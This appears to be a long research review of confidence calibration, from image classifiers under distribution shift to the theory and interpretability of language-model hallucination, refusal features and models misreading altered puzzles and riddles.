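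Their shifted pictures included corrupted photographs, drawings and sculptures, but all of them showed ImageNet classes. The results therefore apply to familiar classes in new forms and are not direct evidence about unfamiliar ones, such as airplanes shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Minderer and colleagues also warn that ECE depends on the number of bins. In one comparison, that number determined whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones.

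### Newer vision and multimodal models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite problem in three newer networks, which were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly but had an ECE of 9.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for an older, less accurate vision transformer.

Calibration can improve under shift if a network starts out underconfident. Suppose a network is 80 percent confident and 88 percent accurate on familiar pictures. If blur reduces both to 75 percent, the network becomes perfectly calibrated, but only because its initial underconfidence happens to offset the larger drop in accuracy. Hekler and colleagues saw this effect on newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes. The ECE of the three newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older ones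 rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

Temperature scaling can undo this lucky cancellation. On familiar pictures, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 percent by raising the network's confidence. But on corrupted pictures, it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 1.8 points at the second-highest intensity of corruption and 3.4 points at the highest.

The improvement under shift did not extend to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to classify skin lesions, corrupting the images increased both classification and calibration errors. They therefore attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than to network design. Minderer and colleagues had leaned toward design as the explanation, because a 300-fold increase in training pictures had no consistent effect on calibration. The two studies tested different networks,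 and neither isolated the cause.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for practical remedies. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as new scanners and locations. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. The best results came from ensembles of adapted networks, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

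Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the temperature also helped single networks, even when the task was medical. This probably worked because pictures with no correct label push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on every input. That would also explain why adding them often made calibration worse on familiar images. The textures were used only to set the temperature, so the experiment does not show that the networks could recognize novel inputs.

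Studies from 2026 still report large calibration errors under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling left one model's expected calibration error almost unchanged, at 40.3 percent compared with 40.0 percent before. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows away from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence.

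Calibration can also weaken in multimodal models. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked models that process text, images and sound to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. When the researchers corrupted all three kinds of input, the average ECE of four models rose from 5.8 to 10.5 percent, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17.1 to 31.5 percent. The ECE figures are rough because there were only three levels of confidence, but the second measure does not depend on converting those levels into percentages.

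### What recalibration for a new setting requires

The direct solution is to collect labeled examples from the new setting and fit the temperature to them. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that such labels are often unavailable and shows that fitting the temperature to the original data can leave a model worse calibrated in the new setting than if it had not been corrected.

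*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that engineers without labels from a new setting can't estimate a classifier's accuracy there unless they assume something about how the setting differs, because the same unlabeled inputs are compatible with different accuracies.

A simple classifier can illustrate the problem. It answers "cat" for pointed ears and "dog" for floppy ones. In the original setting, cats and dogs are equally common, and 80 percent of cats but only 20 percent of dogs have pointed ears. Both answers are therefore right 80 percent of the time. In the new setting, 680 of 1,000 unlabeled pictures show pointed ears. At least three explanations fit:

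| What changed | "Cat" is right for pointed ears | "Dog" is right for floppy ears |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears became more common, but mean the same as before | 80% | 80% |
| Cats now make up 80% of the animals | 94% | 50% |
| 360 of the pictures show foxes, all with pointed ears | 38% | 80% |

The first explanation is called covariate shift, and the second is label shift, a change in how common the known classes are. If engineers know which of the two applies, they can correct the model's confidence without new labels. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a method for covariate shift, tested on networks trained on ImageNet photographs and then given sketches to classify. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was above 55 percent without correction and often below 15 percent with it.

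The foxes violate both assumptions. Under covariate shift, pointed ears remain as strong a sign of a cat as before, and under label shift, only the proportions of cats and dogs change. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) explicitly assumes that the new data contains no new classes.

Labeled examples help only if they include foxes, which rules out any sample collected before the foxes arrived. Recalibrating on examples that include them could lower the confidence for pointed ears to the correct average of 38 percent, but real cats would get 38 percent too. If the foxes then left, the classifier would be badly underconfident. Someone could use the labeled foxes to train a new "fox" class, but that goes beyond recalibration and would not cover the next unknown animal.

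### Moving between hospitals

In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of three pretrained networks to decide whether a patient needed a referral for diabetic eye disease. They trained the classifiers on 3,662 photographs from a hospital in India and tested them on 1,744 from a French hospital.

After temperature scaling, the three classifiers had an ECE of 1.4 to 2.2 percent on the Indian photographs and 8.6 to 14.9 percent on the French ones. The temperatures fitted on the Indian photographs barely changed the ECE on the French ones, reducing it by 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points for two classifiers and increasing it by 0.2 points for the third.

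The classifier with the lowest ECE in France was also the worst at identifying patients who needed a referral, with an AUROC of 69.7 percent compared with 91.5 percent for the best classifier. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that many of its probabilities were close to 50 percent, which can keep the ECE low even when the predictions are poor.

None of these errors involved a novel class, because the photographs from both hospitals were labeled on the same five-grade scale. The cameras and patients differed, and 40.6 percent of the photographs from India called for a referral, compared with 26.2 percent of those from France. A correction that assumed only covariate shift or only label shift would probably have been wrong, then. When the researchers asked for the exact grade, two of the three classifiers identified none of the 270 French photographs of mild disease.

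Other medical systems also lose calibration on data from a new source. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* reports that, without recalibration, a heart-disease classifier's average ECE rose from 12.4 to 21.0 percent on recordings from another source. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on outside images from 21.1 to 11.6 percent, but that was still more than three times the 3.4 percent on the original data.

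A more targeted correction can work when engineers know what changed. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) studied a breast-cancer classifier whose ECE rose from 13 to 29 percent on images from an unfamiliar scanner. They corrected its scores by rank, without any labels. For example, they replaced a score higher than 90 percent of the new scanner's scores with the score that was higher than 90 percent of the original scanner's. This lowered the ECE to 14 percent, and images from about 250 patients were enough for the correction to work.

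The method assumes that only the imaging has changed and that cancer is about as common among the new patients as among the old. It would make the new scores match the old distribution even if some images showed something the classifier had never learned, so those images would also get ordinary-looking scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

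## Why pretraining leads language models to invent missing facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can invent facts after pretraining because it is well calibrated, at least to its training text. An overconfident classifier, by contrast, is poorly calibrated. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Researchers call the result a base model, and developers turn it into a chatbot through further stages, known as post-training.

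Base models repeat some of the false statements in their training documents, but Kalai and colleagues prove that they would produce falsehoods even if every document were true. The proof allows for exceptions, such as a model that always writes "I don't know" or one that only copies true training documents. Neither states a falsehood, but both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to produce the same variety of text as the training source, in the same proportions.

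### From writing statements to judging them

The proof depends on a link between writing true statements and recognizing them. A model that cannot tell a person's true birthday from 364 false ones will usually write a false one. Kalai and colleagues make this precise in three steps:

1. Divide all plausible strings of text into a set *V* of valid strings and a set *E* of errors. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and so is "I don't know", but "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in *E*.
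2. Set a test called "Is it valid?", or IIV. Half the test strings come from the training source, which contains only valid strings. The other half are random picks from *E*, with every error equally likely.
3. Use the language model to take the test. If it gives a string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set, label the string valid. Otherwise, label it an error. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv.

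For any base model, the two error rates then satisfy:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid strings, and *δ* measures a mismatch between the model and its training source. If *A* is the set of strings that the model rates above the threshold, then *δ* = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, where *p̂*(*A*) is how often the model produces strings in *A* and *p*(*A*) is how often the training source does.

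Suppose the only strings are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model has no information about which is true. It gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test labels every date an error and is wrong on the half of its examples that are true.

| Quantity | Value for the ignorant model |
|---|---|
| err_iiv | 50% |
| Valid strings divided by errors | 1/364, or 0.3% |
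| *δ* | 0, since no string is above the threshold |
| Lowest possible err, according to the bound | 99.7% |
| Actual err | 364/365, or 99.7% |

If the model had learned the date and gave it all the probability, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would allow a model with no errors.

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. The factor of 2 comes from the false strings above it. Each adds more than 1/|*E*| to the model's error rate but only half of 1/|*E*| to err_iiv, because half the test is divided equally among all the false strings.

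The test wrongly rejects valid strings that fall below the threshold. If these make up 30 percent of the training source, they add 15 percentage points to err_iiv. By the definition of *δ*, the model also produces strings below the threshold about 30 percent of the time, give or take *δ*. All but a few of those outputs must be errors, because there are only |*V*| valid strings and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

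A similar bound holds when the model answers questions. The ratio then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound is therefore informative only when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. It is almost uninformative for yes-or-no questions, for which Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result.

### Why training keeps *δ* small

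*δ* measures miscalibration more narrowly than the expected calibration error does, because it compares the model with its training source at a single threshold. If the model produces strings above the threshold 70 percent of the time and the source does so 60 percent of the time, *δ* is 0.1.

Pretraining usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the training text a higher probability. The model in this example could lower its cross-entropy by making every string above the threshold slightly less likely and every other string slightly more likely. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* is exactly how fast cross-entropy begins to change under such an adjustment. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers cross-entropy, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, *δ* must be close to zero.

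*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind. It sorts a model's possible answers into groups and defines calibration over those groups. The model is then perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a matching type would reduce its cross-entropy. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions also fit the argument. The base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers instead of minimizing cross-entropy.

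### Facts that appear only once

The bound does not give the size of err_iiv, so Kalai and colleagues analyze it for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays come close to this, because knowing a million people's birthdays does not help you work out the next person's.

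A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. Suppose ten training examples give birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from the obituaries of two other people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 2/4, or 50 percent.

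This rate can be used to estimate how often unseen facts will come up, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 of the first 100 insects in a net belong to species that appear only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 20 percent, however many species the stream contains. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20 percent suggests that about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the training source would concern people whose birthdays were not in the training data. A model that imitates the source will make such statements about as often, and it will nearly always get the date wrong.

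The theorem for arbitrary facts says that, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min |*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

|*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and "min" selects the question with the fewest. For birthdays it is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and a billion training examples, the second term is 0.55 percent and the third is 0.50 percent. The model's error rate must therefore be at least about 19 percent minus *δ*. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 percent and the bound falls to about 8 percent minus *δ*.

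The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong, since the model may have memorized them all.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound could not be much higher. They describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate in the billion-example case would be at most about 20 percent. It memorizes every birthday in its training data. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the training source does, and otherwise picks a date at random.

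### Why the error looks like an answer

That imaginary model also shows why an invented fact looks ordinary. Text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a base model learns that a date belongs there and what a date looks like, but it has no pattern from which to learn the right one. When it imitates such text, it supplies a well-formed date in the same plain, assured style. In their post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues contrast birthdays with spelling and matching parentheses, which follow consistent rules and which large models rarely get wrong.

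Other errors occur when a model fails to learn or apply a pattern. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the wrong counts mainly to a poor model rather than to missing knowledge. A better model can learn to count letters, though it still can't deduce a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

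A base model that invents a missing date is like a cat-and-dog classifier that labels an airplane as a cat or a dog. Both divide a fixed amount of probability among outputs that were common in training. The base model could write "I don't know" instead, but that is unlikely where its training text normally gives a date.

The comparison fails for the input, because the birthday question, unlike the airplane, is not unfamiliar. The theorem assumes that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error. Their example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly.

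The probabilities also differ. The classifier's 98 percent for "dog" is badly wrong, but 1/365 is the right probability for each date if the model knows nothing about the person. The model goes wrong when it picks one of those dates and states it without the odds. Temperature scaling can't help, because the probabilities are already correct and equal. Stating the odds would be honest but awkward, as Kalai and colleagues show with the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

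### Experiments with rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models invent more when more of their training facts appear only once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers varied how often examples repeated, trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate another 10,000.

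As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. An error rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theory, because the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose too. Miao and Kearns found the same general relationship in four small language models that they trained further on invented biographies, but they warn that the numbers varied too much between models to serve as a formula.

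The bound implies that good calibration forces a model to make errors, so they also tested whether making a model worse calibrated would reduce them. Late in the training of T5-Small, one of the four models, they repeated a random 5 percent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the rate of false statements fell by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have continued to improve without the repetition.

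Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the model generate more of the facts it had learned well and fewer uncertain ones. It could also make the model repeat those facts regardless of the topic. The effect depended on the kind of model. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. These experiments support the predicted direction, but they used small, old models and simple facts. They also altered fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower dataset, rather than pretraining.

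### Facts with some pattern, and models with limited memory

Many facts are only partly predictable. A person's name is little help in guessing their birthday but may be a good clue to their first language. The theorem does not cover such partial clues. An earlier version of the theory, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), excludes them even more completely by assuming that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

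Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this assumption leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything, because true statements are so rare among all possible ones that an unseen statement would almost always be false. The researchers add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these has a 20 to 50 percent chance of being true, a model that draws on them can expect one to four falsehoods for every discovery.

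To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results newer than the models' original training data. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. A high singleton rate may therefore be a sign of both more invention and more successful guessing, depending on how closely the facts follow patterns.

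A different criticism is that missing data may not be the main problem. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts that purely random facts explain hallucination and asks how the theory deals with a model's limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues' paper does discuss models too weak to represent a pattern, but the commentary covers only the paper's abstract and introduction. The singleton theorem, however, does not account for how much a model can store.

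Guo and Li (2026, *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*) offer an explanation based on storage. They imagine a model that has seen every fact of some arbitrary kind, such as which 13-digit numbers are in use, and must judge whether a given number is in use. A model with unlimited memory could be right every time, but one with limited memory has to compress the list.

One might expect such a model to forget some facts or become unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that, when true facts are rare and cross-entropy measures the errors, the most efficient solution is to give every true fact the same high confidence and to give that confidence to some false ones too. If *q* is the share of false claims that receive it, the memory needed for each fact is:

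memory per fact = log₂(1/*q*) bits

With 10 bits per fact, *q* is 1/1,024. Since there are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, the model would confidently accept almost 10 billion false ones. No confidence threshold could remove them without also removing the true facts. The errors could be divided differently, but with the same memory, a stricter rule for accepting claims makes the model reject more true ones.

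Guo and Li's experiments roughly matched the theory. Small networks trained on random strings gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10,000 random numbers or real book identifiers. Its scores carried 14 to 22 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. The models in these tests judged claims rather than writing answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about invented birthdays.

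The two theories are compatible. A model may invent a birthday because it never saw the right one, or accept a false one because it stored the right one too crudely. More training data would help with the missing birthday but could make the storage problem worse. Guo and Li note that letting the model look facts up relieves the shortage of memory. Lookup can also supply facts missing from the training data.

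### Whether invention is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's technique for comparing infinite sets. They number every possible model, in every state of training, starting from 0, and number every possible question in the same way. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a similar construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

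The proof is valid, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that happens to be the designated answer. They also choose the correct answers to make the models fail, so the proof does not show how often a model would be wrong about questions that people ask. A model could fail on every question longer than a billion words, which is infinitely many questions, without any user noticing. A later paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes this objection.

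Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A system could use a database of answers and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" or "3+8", and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate in their sense.

Their bound allows this because such a system is badly calibrated to ordinary text. Suppose the training source answers birthday questions with a date 90 percent of the time and with "I don't know" 10 percent of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that reply 90 percentage points more often than the source does, so *δ* is 0.9. With *δ* that large, the bound permits an error rate of zero.

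Miscalibration alone is not enough to avoid false statements, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the 2023 framework, in which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true ones are rare. They prove that any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The framework does not include questions or treat "I don't know" differently from other statements, so the result does not rule out a model that avoids falsehoods by abstaining.

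*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a dilemma in which a model either refuses to answer, which reveals that it is incomplete, or attempts an answer and hallucinates. But a model that refuses has not stated a falsehood, and a person asking about a birthday is much better off with a refusal than with a made-up date.

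Much of the dispute is therefore about whether abstention counts as failure. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input. It instead examines coverage, meaning how many inputs a hallucination-free system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. The database and calculator have almost no coverage, and users want a chatbot that answers far more.

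Post-training can change how often a model abstains, so chatbots don't necessarily behave like base models. The LessWrong commentary repeated the birthday question that DeepSeek-V3 had answered with three wrong dates. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they did not know. DeepSeek's newer default model again invented three dates, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. When the prompt explicitly gave it the option to say it didn't know, it did so. One question is limited evidence, but it shows that the same model, with the same training data, can invent a date under one wording and abstain under another.

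## When a language model recognizes a name or a question but lacks the answer

If a chatbot invents a birthday under one wording of a question and abstains under another, whether it answers can't depend only on the facts in its training data. For questions about people, places and works, it also depends on whether the model recognizes the name. Researchers have found internal signals of this recognition in several models, and have sometimes changed a model's answers by altering those signals. But a model can recognize a name and lack the requested fact, and it may then answer when it should abstain.

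### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots, declines some questions and invents answers to others. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each active mainly for one recognizable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. For a given question, they diagrammed which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of its reply. They then tested the diagram by turning features up or down and rerunning the model.

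When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and declined to answer because it had no information about anyone of that name. Features related to sport pushed it toward naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly toward an apology. That group is active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the group and the model replied "Basketball".

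This default probably comes from post-training. Without the chat format, the same model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a base model might.

Some invented numbers can show how the arrangement fails. Suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 5, the push toward answering is always 3, and the stronger of the two wins.

| Name and fact | Suppression by known name | "Can't answer" signal left | Result |
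|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 0 | 5 | Refusal |
| Known name, known fact | 4 | 1 | Correct answer |
| Known name, missing fact | 3 | 2 | Invented answer |

The model behaved roughly as the last row describes when the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper in his field that other people had written. Several "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

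In the opposite intervention, turning on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model answer, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked were also large compared with the features' normal activity. The diagram is therefore incomplete, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

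### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

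separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active for 90 percent of known entities and 5 percent of unknown ones has a score of 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. The best features of each kind worked across all four types of entity. For example, a known-entity feature was active for the film title "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity feature was active for "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

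Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could strengthen it by adding that direction:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength. The researchers tested this on the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction.

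The features came from the base model's activations but affected refusals in the chat model, so post-training may have connected refusal to a signal the base model already had. The features also affect whether the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, carry information about a named entity to the point where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even when the name was known.

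Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They also had to add directions about twice as large as the activations. The interventions show that the features can control refusal, but they provide less evidence about how much the features contribute in ordinary use.

A model can also recognize names almost perfectly while almost never refusing to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Before a model began its answer, a simple measure of activation concentration distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 95 to 100 percent, whatever the model's size. Yet an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, found two refusals and one hedged reply. The prompt asked for one sentence on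 who the person was and did not offer the option to abstain.

Recognition was also a poor guide to whether the models had the facts. The smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest, but it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, compared with about 19 for the largest. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33.

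### When a wrong answer resembles a memory

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is drawing on something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. This association helps a model say where Obama lived or worked, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu.

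Researchers asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions. When it answered wrongly, they blocked its attention to the name in the question and measured how much the probabilities of its possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated with the name. Of the 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were not.

Existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 86 to 93 percent, but the range for associated errors was 48 to 69 percent, so some detectors did no better than guessing. Associated errors made up about 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent of those about the most popular. A detector that works well on obscure names may therefore miss many of the errors in answers about famous people.

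The researchers' sorting of the errors guarantees some of the similarity, because they defined associated errors as those that depend heavily on the name. But the researchers also disrupted the model's activations at other points and found that associated errors and correct answers depended on those activations in similar ways, so the similarity is less likely to be only a result of the sorting.

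### Models with a different default

Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answers by default. Given 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147.

The model refused only questions about recent events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to have depended on a recent date in the question rather than on whether the model had the answer.

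Kazei found a direction in the model's activations that separated cases where it was about to refuse from cases where it was about to give a wrong answer. Kazei then shifted the activations along that direction just before the model began to reply. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind.

| Original reply | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Toward refusal | 97% opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one |
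| Refusal | Toward answering | 77% became wrong answers |
| Correct answer | Toward answering | 93% stayed correct |

Most of the other pushed replies to the wrongly answered questions began with words such as "As of 2024" but still gave an answer. Making the model start with such words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of complete refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, while the rest follows from ordinary next-token prediction. When pushed to answer questions it had refused, the model got most of them wrong, so the push didn't reveal hidden knowledge.

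Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marked invented answers, and found none. This model may invent an answer when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. But the dictionary only partly reconstructed the activations, so the search could have missed such a feature.

The same method made Gemma 2 2B refuse 30 to 40 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random pushes of the same size. Llama 3.2 3B already refused 97.5 percent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, which left few wrong answers to test. Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or refuses by default. Both models are very small by current standards, so these results don't show what today's largest models do by default.

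### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A whole question can also be familiar. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial by changing as little of the text as possible. One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all of them end up the same color?

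They can't, and the proof uses the remainders when we divide each number by 3:

1. The remainders for 13, 15 and 17 are 1, 0 and 2, which are all different.
2. Each meeting takes one chameleon from two of the colors and adds two to the third. Adding 2 changes a remainder in the same way as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together and stay different.
3. If every chameleon were the same color, the other two colors would both have zero chameleons and therefore equal remainders, which is impossible.

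The altered puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, those 30 turn maroon and all 47 are the same color, so the answer is yes. Anyone who repeats the original proof will answer no, because they have missed that two of the remainders are now equal (0, 0 and 2).

The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the trivial ones, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. To check whether the simple logic was the problem, the researchers rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was at least part of the cause.

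Reasoning at length does not always stop a model from mistaking an unfamiliar problem for a familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an altered version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model that answered directly gave the correct answer, that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, treated the infertility as temporary and applied the usual Fibonacci growth.

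In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on well-known riddles and altered versions of them. One well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave a few riddles to each of 100 people.

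| Respondents | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 percent came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To measure memorization, the researchers gave the models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked for the rest. The more of a riddle a model could reproduce, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, and riddles that are easy to memorize may differ in other ways.

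Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91 percent accuracy across both kinds of riddle and took most of the altered ones literally. Each of the other eight models treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how well the newer ones do with it. But a language model can evidently handle most altered riddles even when it answers directly.

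### Altered animals and logos

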